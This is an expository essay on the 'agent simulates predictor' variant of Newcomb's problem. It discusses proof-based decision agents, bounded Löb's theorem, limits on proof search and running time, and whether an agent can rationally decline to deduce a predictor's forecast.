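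### A version without limits on length

In each of LaVictoire's two models, one party's search is limited and the other's is unlimited, so the limit might be what produces the result. He removed the limit in *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, where he credits the idea to Jessica Taylor.

This version uses Π1 sentences, each of which asserts that every whole number passes some test that a program can complete in finite time. "PA is consistent" is one, because it asserts that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. The system PA+Π1 consists of PA with every true Π1 sentence as an extra axiom. No ordinary program can list these axioms, but a program with a halting oracle can recognise them by checking whether a search for a number that fails the test ever halts. Searching all the proofs of PA+Π1 exhaustively requires a second-level oracle, which determines whether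 programs that use a halting oracle halt. An ordinary halting oracle is enough to search all the proofs of ZFC.

The lemma carries over. If φ is any sentence built from Π1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not", then ZFC proves

φ ↔ □PA+Π1(φ).

If φ is true, then PA+Π1 proves it, because each true Π1 sentence in φ is an axiom of PA+Π1 and each false one has a counterexample that PA can check by calculation. Conversely, everything PA+Π1 proves is true, because ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound.

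The results are the same as before. An agent that searches ZFC proofs one-boxes against a predictor that searches PA+Π1 proofs, and gets $1,000,000. If the agent searches PA+Π1 proofs and the predictor searches ZFC proofs, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. These results don't depend on proof length, so the commenter's correction doesn't affect them.

Consistency axioms cannot always replace the oracle. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. LaVictoire conjectured that, for a simple class of problems, a predictor using PA+n for large enough n could always predict an agent that moves to the next theory in this sequence each time a proof search fails. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample. It also describes a problem in which the agent does worse than a program that always takes the same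 action. The post suggests giving the predictor all the true sentences of some class as axioms, which is how PA+Π1 works.

### Whether the predictor's axiom is an unfair advantage

Slepnev gives the predictor an axiom about the agent but gives the agent no corresponding axiom about the predictor. This can seem unfair, as if the agent loses because it lacks one.

The agent would lose even if the predictor lacked the extra axiom. Slepnev had not specified what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way, and a reader suggested that it should fill the opaque box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. Slepnev expected the agent to two-box under this rule as well, because it can trace the predictor and so finds proofs that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The axiom lets the predictor work out what the agent will do, but the box stays empty with or without it, because a predictor with a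 sound proof system cannot prove the falsehood that this agent one-boxes. A program that just returns "one-box" would still get $1,000,000.

Slepnev also could not have evened the contest by giving each party an axiom that the other's system is consistent. Call the systems S and T, and suppose each proves the other consistent. If T were inconsistent, S could verify a finite proof of this. S would then prove T both consistent and inconsistent, so S would be inconsistent too. T can prove all of this, and it also proves that S is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent, and the same argument applies to S. At most one party can have such an axiom without making both systems inconsistent.

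Under the reader's rule, the agent would gain nothing from the stronger axioms as well as the longer search. It could still trace the predictor and would still take the extra $1,000.

### Whether two-boxing is right for an agent that cannot trust the predictor

The other defence of the agent is that it ought to two-box because its proof system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The agent has calculated that the box is empty, and it has no proof that the result of this calculation depends on what it does.

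The commenter who suggested this defence also gave a reason to be uncomfortable with it. The agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 but fails to prove that it pays $1,000,000. If proofs about an action the agent won't take are worthless, one would expect the agent to find both proofs or neither.

The version with second-level oracles weakens the defence further. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π1. Lacking this assurance was supposed to excuse the simulating agent for two-boxing, but the agent in this version has it and still two-boxes. Consistency guarantees only that ZFC proves no false Π1 sentences. The agent's choice depends on what it finds with a second-level oracle, and sentences about that can be more complex than Π1. The agent would have to know that ZFC is right about these sentences too, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

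Suppose the agent could make that assumption as well. It would trace the predictor, find that ZFC proves it will two-box, and accept that conclusion. From that, it could prove any sentence beginning "if the agent one-boxes", including "if the agent one-boxes, the payoff is $1,001,000". It would act on that proof and one-box, so its system would have proved something false. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* warns more generally that an agent able to work out its own decision can find spurious arguments for any decision. A sound agent of this design therefore cannot both find a proof of what it will choose and trust that proof.

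So better axioms would not remove the agent's ignorance. The defence is correct that, given what the agent has derived, two-boxing gets it $1,000 instead of nothing. But the defence depends on the assumption that the agent must complete the derivation and then act on the best payoff it has proved. A different agent might stop its search early, or find the proof and not use it, though Slepnev's agent can do neither.

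## Stopping early: limits on one's own proof search and running time

Slepnev's agent loses because it searches long enough to work out what the predictor does, so an obvious remedy is to shorten the search. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, a forum post by the researcher Abram Demski, gives an example in which this works, then explains why it is hard to turn into a general rule.

### An agent that stops in time

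The predictor in the example reasons in PA+Con(PA), which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. It spends time T1 looking for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box only if it finds one. The agent reasons in PA and has a much longer time, T2, which is enough to trace the predictor's whole search. If it uses all of T2, it two-boxes and gets $1,000.

Suppose that it stops at T0 instead, which is far less than T1 but long enough to find some useful proofs. It can then reason as follows:

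1. If it one-boxes, its whole run takes at most T0 steps.
2. A record of that run, written out step by step, is a proof that it one-boxes.
3. The predictor has time to find this proof, and will therefore fill the box.
4. So one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

The agent doesn't need to know whether PA+Con(PA) is sound, only that the predictor can find one particular proof. Like LaVictoire's trusting agent, it won't find a proof of a better outcome as long as the predictor's system is sound. We have good reason to think the system is sound, even though the agent can't prove it, so we can expect the agent to one-box and get $1,000,000.

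T0 has to be very small compared with T1, because each step the agent takes lengthens the record that the predictor has to find. If the record is 1,000 symbols long, the predictor may have to try about 2^1,000 strings, even with a two-symbol alphabet. A shorter argument about the agent's design might exist, but the agent can't rely on one without proving that it exists.

A cap helps an agent that lacks the axioms needed to trust the predictor. With those axioms, LaVictoire's agent could one-box without limiting its search.

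An agent permanently capped at T0 would do well against this predictor but badly on any problem whose answer takes longer to find. Ideally the agent would stop at T0 here and continue to T2 on other problems, but the commenter saw no way to get this behavior by shortening the proof search.

### Why it is hard to know when to stop

The agent would have to conclude something like this: "If I stop now and one-box, the predictor can prove that I do, and I get $1,000,000. If I carry on, it can't prove what I do, so I get at most $1,000." To prove this, the agent must reach a proof length at which it has already checked that the predictor proves nothing false in the time available, and at which the predictor could still prove what the agent does if the agent acted then.

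The agent needs the check to rule out a payoff of $1,001,000. Without it, the agent might carry on, take both boxes and find that the predictor had mistakenly "proved" that it would one-box. The capped agent could ignore this possibility because it could not carry on. An agent that can carry on needs an upper limit on what it would gain by doing so. If it stopped at the first attractive proof, it would also stop in problems where more thought would have led to a better result.

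The agent can check the predictor directly by going through all the proofs it could write, but this takes roughly as long as the predictor's own search. By then, the agent has run for far too long for the predictor to trace it. The agent can check the predictor and still be predicted only if the agent has a shortcut for the check or the predictor has a shortcut for predicting the agent.

Predicting late decisions may also require stronger axioms. If an agent acts only after a search has failed, a predictor must prove that the search fails, and proving that something is unprovable requires an assumption of consistency. Suppose there are ten possible actions and, for each one, a problem that rewards the agent only if the predictor's system proves that the agent takes that action. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tentatively suggested that a decision theory could win all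 ten problems only if the predictor had at least nine consistency axioms beyond PA.

Another comment on Demski's post gives a reason to settle the matter early anyway, because an agent that decides early can still put the choice off, but one that decides late can't go back and choose sooner. This only helps an agent that can already tell at the early stage whether to wait.

### What bounded Löb's theorem rules out

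The first commenter thought it "very unlikely" that any proof length satisfies both conditions, "due to bounded Löb", but gave no proof. Bounded Löb's theorem is a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves it for a family of statements at once.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □ₙ mean "there is a proof of at most n characters that". Suppose a proof system can prove, for every k in a single proof, that

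□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

If the system can prove that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of p(k) of length at most f(k), then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The function f must be computable and grow fast enough. Writing down k takes about log k characters, and a proof that a certain proof exists may be longer than the proof itself. Critch expects well-designed systems to keep this expansion to a constant factor, in which case any computable f that grows faster than log k is enough.

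The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ(k), equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can also prove that this proof exists. Together these give a proof of p(k) that is shorter than f(k), for large enough k.
2. By the starting assumption, p(k) is then true.
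3. The system has now proved "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", which is equivalent to ψ(k).
4. That proof covers all large k, so applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. This fits within g(k), so ψ(k) does have a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof of limited length that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough. This follows from the theorem because "if there is a short proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then it does" is true by design. The result is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for the other, and Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got it wrong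 or gave an invalid argument. The example shows that a cap on proof length doesn't stop an agent from reasoning in a circle about itself, which is useful here because it leads to cooperation.

The circularity makes it hard for the agent to decide when to stop. Let p(k) be the statement "the agent one-boxes" when k sets the limits on both searches. The agent tries to prove that if the predictor proves p(k), then p(k) is true. Every PA proof is also a proof in PA+Con(PA), so trusting the predictor means trusting PA's proofs up to the same length. If the agent could prove this implication for every k at once, then for each large k, PA would have a proof of only about log k characters that the agent one-boxes.

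An agent that found that proof would know its own choice before making it. As before, it could then find a spurious proof in favour of the other action and act on it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, an agent that takes the best proven payoff and searches far enough to find these proofs can't have this general trust in the predictor. This supports the comment's claim, but only for a single proof that covers every k.

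The agent faces one predictor with a fixed limit, so a proof in PA can always show that the predictor's forecast is right by tracing both programs to the end. Only the length of the shortest such proof is in question. Adapting Critch's argument to a single sentence suggests that a proof that the predictor is trustworthy can't be much shorter than the proofs it covers, unless that sentence has a short proof anyway.

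Suppose the predictor searches proofs of up to 1,000 characters, and proving it trustworthy takes at least 100 characters. With an alphabet of two symbols, trying every string of 100 characters takes about 10^30 attempts. If this agent searches long enough to trust the predictor, its run is too long for the predictor to trace in 1,000 characters. If Pudlák's conjecture is true, checking the predictor may be harder still, because the predictor's system has a consistency axiom that the agent's lacks.

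This argument assumes that the agent searches by brute force and that the predictor has to trace the agent's run. A better search procedure, or a short general argument about the agent's design, might satisfy both conditions. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the commenter's "very unlikely" is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has proved it. The commenter also expected a logical inductor to have a suitable window, because it can learn to trust a stronger logic without proving it sound.

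Stevens (2016) raised a different difficulty with Critch's paper, based on non-standard models of arithmetic. These satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain extra "numbers" larger than any ordinary one, and an agent that reasons in first-order logic can't tell whether it is working in such a model. This could matter for claims about proofs of any length, but it matters less for a predictor with a fixed limit on proof length, because there are only finitely many strings of up to 1,000 characters, and the same ones are proofs in every model.

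### A predictor that runs the agent for N steps

Slepnev's limited predictor problem avoids the question of whether the predictor's axioms are sound, because the predictor just runs the agent for N steps. If the agent has answered by then, the predictor predicts that answer; otherwise it predicts two-boxing. A program that immediately returns "one-box" gets $1,000,000 for any reasonable N. Slepnev wanted a general-purpose agent that would work out from the world's source code that it should do the same. He at first expected to find one that succeeded for every N above some bound.

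A halting oracle makes this possible. The agent hands the difficult questions to the oracle, which answers instantly, so there is a provable limit on the agent's running time. If N is above that limit, the oracle can confirm that the simulation will finish and that the forecast will match the agent's choice, so the agent one-boxes. The predictor must also be able to simulate the agent's calls to the oracle. No real program can do this, and the solution works because unlimited reasoning takes the agent no time.

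Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself, and the search fails if N is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of N is much shorter than N's own digits. Suppose N is a random number with a million binary digits:

1. The predictor's program has to contain N, so it is more than a million bits long.
2. Any proof about the world has to quote the world's program, so it is longer still.
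3. An agent that tries all shorter strings first must go through about 2^1,000,000 of them, and N is no larger than that.
4. The agent is still searching when the predictor stops the simulation, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing.

In general, the proof is longer than log N bits, so an exhaustive search takes more than N steps. Raising N gives the agent more time but doesn't help, because a larger random number takes more bits to write down.

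A large N isn't a problem in itself. One reader offered 3^^^3, which takes five characters to write and is equal to a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. When N is large and has a short definition, the proof can be short too, and Slepnev described an agent that succeeds in such cases by reasoning about its own running time. Call it A:

1. A searches for proofs of the form "if A returns a in fewer than g(L) steps, the payoff is u", where L is the length of the proof. It continues until it has one for each action.
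2. A then searches proofs of up to f(L) characters, where L is now the length of the longest proof it found. If it finds a proof that it won't take a certain action in the time allowed, it takes that action.
3. If it finds no such proof, it takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

The function f grows quickly, and g(L) is an upper bound on the running time of the whole procedure. Step 2 protects the agent from misleading proofs about actions it won't take, though the step looks perverse.

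The mention of running time in step 1 makes the useful proof easy to find. If A returns "one-box" in fewer than N steps, the predictor's simulation finishes and gives the same answer, however A arrived at it. A reader asked whether A needed the time limit, since any proof would still have to take it into account. Slepnev wasn't certain, but without the limit A would have to prove that it finishes in time. The reader eventually agreed that this had no obvious short proof.

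A succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the useful proof. If f(L) = 10^L, then g(L) is doubly exponential, because A searches all proofs of up to 10^L characters. A useful proof of 1,000 characters would make g(L) roughly 10^(10^1,000). A number such as 10^(10^(10^10)) is larger than that and takes only a few symbols to write. So A can handle limits defined with three exponentials, or in some more compact notation.

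These limits are far beyond any physical computer, so A shows that an agent can reason about its own running time, but it is not a practical design. Slepnev's broader point was that a program can control more than its output. A suitably written program could work out how its payoff depends on its running time or memory use, then choose those as well, and it might even choose to waste time. The limited predictor problem requires less control, because returning the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff.

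### When thinking for longer pays

Wei Dai had described a very similar problem in April 2010, along with one in which answering quickly is a mistake. He was responding to Vladimir Nesov, who had proposed treating the agent's environment as a function of its strategy. Dai didn't think this was possible in general. He later reposted both problems in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*.

In one case, the predictor exactly simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has returned "one-box" by then. The real agent has 10^200 free steps to decide. UDT1 does badly because it takes too long to decide. Slepnev's agent A would do no better if f(L) = 10^L, since g(L) would be below 10^100 only for a proof shorter than two characters. A program that immediately returned "one-box" would get the money.

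In the other problem, the agent sees a million boxes and may take one. The predictor has used 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts it could find, to forecast the agent's choice. It has put $1,000,000 in every box except the one it expects the agent to take. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps and no copy of the predictor's source code.

Here, an agent that stops early gets nothing if the predictor can follow its reasoning to the end. If the predictor can only guess, the agent can expect $999,999 of the $1,000,000 prize. So the agent should use its extra steps on a calculation that has no shortcuts. A long but simple calculation wouldn't help, because the predictor could skip to the result.

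Suppose two programs both choose box 7, one immediately and the other after a calculation that the predictor can't complete. The first finds the box empty, and the second almost certainly finds it full. Both programs have the same strategy, so their payoffs can't be a function of strategy alone. Dai concluded that a decision's predictability can matter as much as the decision itself, and that other properties of the calculation may too.

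Dai wasn't sure that UDT1 fails in these problems for the same reason as in Drescher's. It seems to think for too long both in Drescher's problem and in the one with the 10^100-step simulation, but he warned that the similarity might be superficial. Still, the million boxes show that a general preference for less thinking would be a mistake. Thinking less helps when it makes the agent predictable and the agent benefits from being predictable. Dai then proposed that an agent should also choose how long to think before rewriting itself.

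### Keeping the forecast out of reach

Simulating a predictor and then doing the opposite of its forecast is also the trick behind the standard proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) asks whether an agent could use the same trick to avoid learning things it is better off not knowing.

He begins with the agent's own choice, where a proof about an action the agent won't take can mislead it, as with the $5 and $10 bills. Suppose the correct proofs about payoffs need at most L characters. The agent searches for M steps, enough to check every proof up to slightly more than 2L characters long. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

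This rule prevents misleading proofs. Suppose the agent could prove in L characters that one-boxing pays nothing. Combined with the correct proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, this would give a contradiction, and so a proof that the agent doesn't one-box. That proof would be only slightly longer than 2L, so the agent would find it and one-box. A sound system can't prove a falsehood, so the misleading proof can't exist, and the agent never has to carry out its threat. A reader pointed out that changing M also changes the agent's program, which might make the correct proofs longer. Nesov agreed, and said that L must still be an upper bound on their length after M is chosen.

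To apply the method to ASP, Nesov has the predictor forecast one-boxing only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent two-boxes if it can deduce within M steps that the forecast is one-boxing. If the predictor's system is sound, a forecast of one-boxing must be correct, so the agent can never deduce that forecast within M steps. But it may still prove "if I one-box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing", which is enough for it to prefer one-boxing. Nesov hoped that such an agent might also be simple enough for the predictor to predict.

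Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast two-boxing. Dai pressed the point, arguing that if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, an agent that searches far enough will find a proof of this by simulating the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent doesn't search that far, because it finds the conditional proof early and acts on it, and M is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take.

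So the method also depends on stopping early. The rule can keep the forecast out of reach for M steps, but something else has to ensure that the useful proof is found within that time and that the predictor can follow what the agent does. Nesov's post doesn't establish either, and it lists a formal analysis and a proof that both parties one-box as open problems.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Nesov hadn't proposed a complete decision procedure, but he suggested that the agent might apply the method to any fact it could still predict conditionally on its own choice. He thought this might be a good definition of control over a fact.

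Applying the method everywhere could hurt the agent, because it also affects what others can predict about the agent. A comment under Demski's post describes two ways to respond to a calculation. The agent can tie itself to the calculation by basing its choice on the result, or cut the tie by acting to make the result false. Cutting ties is useful in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. But cutting every tie also removes the short arguments by which a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma could predict that the agent will cooperate.

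The commenter wanted the agent to choose which ties to keep, and to make that choice itself predictable. Others could then foresee that the agent would be easy to predict in Newcomb's problem and hard to predict in matching pennies. But to choose well, the agent would have to know what would happen under patterns of behaviour it doesn't follow, and the commenter had no solution to that problem.

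## Whether an agent can decide not to deduce an easily derivable fact

A cap on running time or proof length keeps an agent from deriving the predictor's forecast, whether or not the agent understands why that helps. Logical self-blinding is more demanding because the agent must recognize that deriving the forecast would lead to a worse result and decline for that reason, even though it has the time and means to derive it. Whether this is coherent depends partly on whether the agent must avoid knowing the forecast or only avoid acting on it.

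### Having the fact and using it

Suppose the forecast is in a sealed envelope on the agent's desk. The agent could leave the envelope sealed, which is self-blinding. It could read the forecast and then choose as if it hadn't. Or it could write down what it will do for each possible forecast, then open the envelope and follow its instructions. This last option is logical updatelessness. It lets the forecast affect the choice, but only in ways the agent settled on beforehand.

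One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N yields only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this, but existing versions of UDT gave it no way to respond by not generating the longer proof. An agent that generated the proof and then ignored it would also succeed, since the trouble lay in using it, but the existing theory didn't support that either. Another suggestion was to let each proof take its own length as a premise, so that long proofs would come with a low payoff and the agent would prefer a short one. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that did this automatically, but said the one he had formalised did not.

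A later comment in a discussion of updatelessness states the same point as a rule. The agent may know how the predictor behaves, but it must not use that knowledge when choosing a policy for responding to that behaviour. Once it has chosen, it may apply the policy to what it knows. ASP then becomes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

A proof-based agent that goes through every string of symbols in order of length can't skip the proofs about the predictor, because it has to look at a proof to see what the proof is about. It can only discard the result. Self-blinding makes more sense for an agent that would have to run the predictor as a separate program, because that agent can choose not to run it.

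Ignoring the forecast also has an advantage over never learning it, because the agent can still use the forecast for something else. Suppose the agent must submit a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. One commenter, defending an algorithm for ASP against such a case, proposed that the agent divide its output into parts and choose each separately. The agent would choose boxes early enough for the predictor to follow, and leave the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to model. The commenter admitted that the agent would need a way to decide how to divide its output.

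An agent that ignores the forecast will normally be ignoring good news. If it reliably one-boxes whatever it finds, a competent predictor fills the box, and an accurate simulation shows that the box is full. The agent then has to turn down the extra $1,000 even though it knows the million dollars is in the box. This differs from one reader's suggestion that the agent should one-box while fully expecting the box to be empty.

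Another commenter tried to build an agent that can do this:

1. The agent looks through the world's program for any part that it can prove returns the same answer as itself.
2. It replaces every such part with a candidate action.
3. It works out the payoff of the altered program for each candidate, and takes the best one.

If the agent can prove that the predictor's answer matches its own, it replaces both answers with each candidate action in turn. It then calculates a payoff of $1,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing. Even if the agent has simulated the predictor and knows the real forecast, it doesn't use that forecast in the comparison.

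The difficulty is in the first step. A critic of the proposal pointed out that this step amounts to looking for a function from the agent's action to its payoff that gives the right payoff for the action the agent actually takes. Many functions do this, including one that returns $1,000 whatever the action. If the agent finds that function first, it has no reason to prefer one-boxing, and if it then two-boxes, the function gives the right payoff. So besides setting the forecast aside, the agent needs the right account of how the forecast depends on its choice, which UDT already had trouble supplying.

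### Why free information should never hurt

The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known argument in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an agent should never turn down free information. Suppose you can have either $400 or a closed box that is equally likely to contain $1,000 or nothing. If you can't look inside, you take the box and expect $500. If you can look first, you take the box when it is full and the $400 when it is empty, so you expect $700.

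In general, for actions a with payoff u(a) and a possible result e of looking,

max over a of E[u(a)] ≤ E[ max over a of E[u(a) | e] ].

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the average value of looking first and then choosing. Looking can't lower the average, because an agent that has looked can still choose whatever it would have chosen without looking.

Good's argument assumes that looking doesn't change how likely each result is. Suppose that whoever fills the box leaves it empty for people who look and fills it half the time for people who don't. Then looking gets you $400, and not looking gets you $500 on average. The two sides of Good's inequality no longer use the same probabilities, so the inequality doesn't apply. ASP has the same structure, since the box is empty for an agent that will work out the forecast and two-box, and full for an agent that will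 one-box without working it out.

How much an agent should mind this depends on its decision theory. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, considers a Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. By EDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If an EDT agent is offered a free look into the opaque box, it knows that it would two-box after looking, whatever it saw. If the predictor is just as accurate about agents that look, the agent values the look at $101,000 and should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to avoid it.

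A CDT agent that faces the boxes after the predictor has finished has no such reason to avoid looking. It thinks the box is equally likely to be full whether it looks or not, and it will two-box either way. Looking and not looking therefore have the same expected value, so Good's inequality holds with equality. A causalist can fairly count the fact that an EDT agent would pay not to look as evidence against EDT.

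Ignorance may also seem useless, because the agent knows in advance how it would respond to each result. Drescher had earlier imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box. You don't need to ask this friend which choice would make you richer, because the answer is "take both" whether the box is full or empty. If you would two-box whichever you learned, there seems to be no reason not to two-box now.

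That inference relies on what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, and it also assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on the choice. A student might prefer not to have revised whether she is going to pass or fail, since revising is dull either way. But she would be wrong to conclude that she shouldn't revise, because her chance of passing depends on it. The same objection applies to the predictor case if the forecast depends on the agent's choice in the sense that matters, but not if only causal dependence matters. A one-boxer takes the first view, so neither Good's theorem nor the sure-thing principle gives her a new reason to simulate the predictor.

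Economists have found a different case in which turning down free information is rational. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti study people whose preferences change over time because they give extra weight to the present. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that smoking a packet tomorrow would bring a smoker 10 units of pleasure and later cause either 15 or 27 units of harm, with equal probability. Tomorrow, the smoker will count future harm at half its size.

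The expected harm is 21, which tomorrow's smoker will count as 10.5, so the smoker will abstain. The smoker will also abstain after learning that the harm is 27, but after learning that it is 15, will count it as 7.5 and smoke. From today's point of view, that is a loss of 5, and it happens half the time. Today's smoker should therefore refuse to find out the harm, even if the information is free.

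In both cases an earlier stage of the agent wants to keep a fact from a later stage that would misuse it. But the smoker's two stages want different things, while an ASP agent wants money both before and after it simulates the predictor, and no one predicts what the smoker will do. The smoker can also avoid learning the fact more easily, because the size of the harm is a fact about the world that thinking alone won't reveal.

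### What abstaining is worth

The gain from abstaining depends on how well the predictor can tell which agents abstain. Suppose that it identifies an agent correctly with probability p, whether or not the agent will simulate it. It fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to abstain. Agents that abstain go on to one-box, and agents that simulate the predictor go on to two-box. Their average payoffs are then

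- abstain and one-box: p × $1,000,000
- simulate and two-box: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000.

Abstaining and simulating have equal expected payoffs when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. At p = 0.6, abstaining is worth $600,000 and simulating $401,000. The break-even point is the same as for EDT in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because the payoffs are the same, although the predictor has to detect a different trait.

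A real predictor might be better at recognising one kind of agent than the other. If it recognises abstainers with probability r and simulators with probability s, abstaining earns more on average whenever r + s is greater than 1.001. For example, if the predictor never fills the box for a simulator (s = 1) but recognises only one abstainer in ten (r = 0.1), abstainers still get $100,000 on average, while simulators get $1,000.

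Abstaining is less attractive if the agent has another use for the forecast. If that use is worth $50,000, abstaining is the better choice only when p is above 0.5255. An agent that can derive the forecast but ignore it in this one decision keeps that value, provided the predictor can tell that the agent will ignore it.

All these figures compare agents with different dispositions, not the acts open to one agent after the predictor has filled its box or left it empty. Given the contents of the box, simulating and two-boxing always pays $1,000 more than abstaining and one-boxing, if the simulation is free. The calculation is therefore useful to someone designing an agent that will later meet such predictors, but it gives no reason to abstain to an agent that is already facing the boxes and cares only about what its acts cause.

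For an agent that can simulate its predictor, deciding whether to do so is a Newcomb's problem. Declining to simulate is evidence that the box is full, but doesn't cause it to be full. A causal decision theorist therefore has no more reason to decline than to one-box, so anyone who rejects one-boxing on causal grounds has no reason to accept this kind of self-blinding. It can only help an agent that would one-box if it didn't know the prediction.

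### Whether a reason to avoid the fact gives the fact away

Even for a one-boxer, there is an argument that deliberate ignorance defeats itself:

1. An agent that avoids the forecast for a reason must believe that deriving it would lead to a worse result.
2. To believe this on good grounds, it needs a model of the predictor and of its own response to each forecast.
3. That model already implies what the forecast is.
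4. An agent able to derive easy consequences will therefore derive the forecast from the model.

So an agent with a good reason to avoid the forecast would already have it, or be one step away.

The first premise is true of a decision to avoid the fact, but an agent can be ignorant of a fact without having decided to be. A program with no instruction to simulate predictors is coherent, but it doesn't choose its ignorance, and its programmer deserves the credit for the $1,000,000 it wins.

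The second premise is also right, though the model can be rough. The agent can use the same short argument as Drescher's predictor to learn, without simulating anything, that agents like itself that simulate the predictor and respond as it would are bound to find an empty box. So not running the simulation is a weaker precaution than it looks. If the agent knows that it is going to simulate the predictor, it can tell what the simulation will show.

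The argument fails at its third premise. The agent learns from its rough model that the box is empty if it simulates the predictor and two-boxes, and full if it abstains and one-boxes. These conditionals give it a reason to abstain, but they don't imply either forecast without a premise about what the agent will do, and the agent doesn't have that premise while it is still deciding.

So an agent can have a reason to avoid deducing the forecast without already knowing it. But once the agent decides to abstain and one-box, it has the missing premise, and the fourth premise applies. If it draws easy conclusions from what it knows, it will conclude that the box is full.

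Whether an agent can decide not to deduce a fact also depends on how easy the fact is to derive. Nobody can decide not to work out whether 6 is even, because understanding the question is enough to answer it, but an agent can easily decline to run a program for a trillion steps. To stay ignorant deliberately, the agent must be able to recognise the danger from a description that takes much less computation to examine than the fact itself. A label such as "predictor" on a program might be enough. Without a label, the agent could finish a calculation that happens to reveal the forecast before noticing what it was.

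### Deciding how much to think

Recognising the danger also takes computation. Suppose that running the predictor takes 1,000 steps, while establishing that learning its output would be harmful takes 10,000. The agent has to read the predictor's program, work out that it forecasts the agent's own choice, and consider how it would respond to each answer. Checking whether this inquiry is worthwhile would require another inquiry, which might take even longer, so at some point the agent has to start computing without first checking whether it should.

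The economist Barton Lipman studied this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...* (1991). An agent that can't work out all the consequences of its options has to choose a method of choosing, then a method for choosing that method, and so on. Lipman showed that this hierarchy can be well defined. If extended far enough, it reaches a set of options that already includes every further decision about how to decide, so another level changes nothing.

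Lipman's framework answers the objection that choosing how much to think is incoherent, but it doesn't give an agent a procedure that will end within a given number of steps. Ordinarily, the drawback of thinking about whether to think is the time it takes. In ASP the time may not matter, but each extra step makes the agent harder for the predictor to follow. If an agent takes 10,000 steps to work through a sound argument for abstaining, a predictor that can follow only 5,000 might be unable to tell what the agent will do. Lipman's framework doesn't account for this problem because his agent faces no such predictor.

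The usual solution is a default rule that the agent follows without justifying it each time, such as "do not run a program that is forecasting your present choice". It ends the regress and is short enough for a predictor to read. It will also fail in some cases. In Dai's problem with the million boxes, the agent did best by being hard to predict, and an agent with this rule might pass up a calculation that would have helped it. Adding enough exceptions to handle such cases would make the rule slower to apply and restart the regress, because the agent would have to decide which exceptions to consider.

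### An agent that knows its own resolve

Suppose an agent abstains from simulating the predictor and resolves to one-box. If it is sure that it will keep its resolution and that the predictor is right, it can infer in a single step that the opaque box is full. It has then learned, without any simulation, the fact it was trying to avoid. If ignorance of that fact was what kept it from taking both boxes, it now needs another reason not to take them.

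An EDT agent that has not simulated the predictor has a different basis for its belief from one that has. The first agent might consider the predictor infallible and give a probability of 0.999 to one-boxing and 0.001 to changing its mind. The box is then full with probability 0.999, but if the agent does change its mind, the predictor will have foreseen it and the box will be empty. The second agent has found a forecast of one-boxing and still gives a probability of 0.001 to two-boxing because it now allows that the forecast might be wrong, in which case the box is full even though the agent two-boxes.

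| | Infers the forecast from its resolve | Has simulated the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the box is full | 0.999 | 1 |
| Probability that it is full, if the agent two-boxes | 0 | 1 |
| Value of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The two agents are almost equally confident that the box is full, yet EDT recommends one-boxing to the first and two-boxing to the second. The first agent's confidence comes from its expectation that it will one-box, so it disappears when the agent supposes that it won't. The second agent's confidence doesn't depend on what it does. A self-blinding agent therefore has to protect the connection between the forecast and its choice, but it can still be nearly certain what the forecast is.

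A comment on proof-based agents makes a similar point about an agent's knowledge of its own decision. According to the comment, having this knowledge "lying around" does no harm unless the agent bases its decision on it instead of on the effects of its actions.

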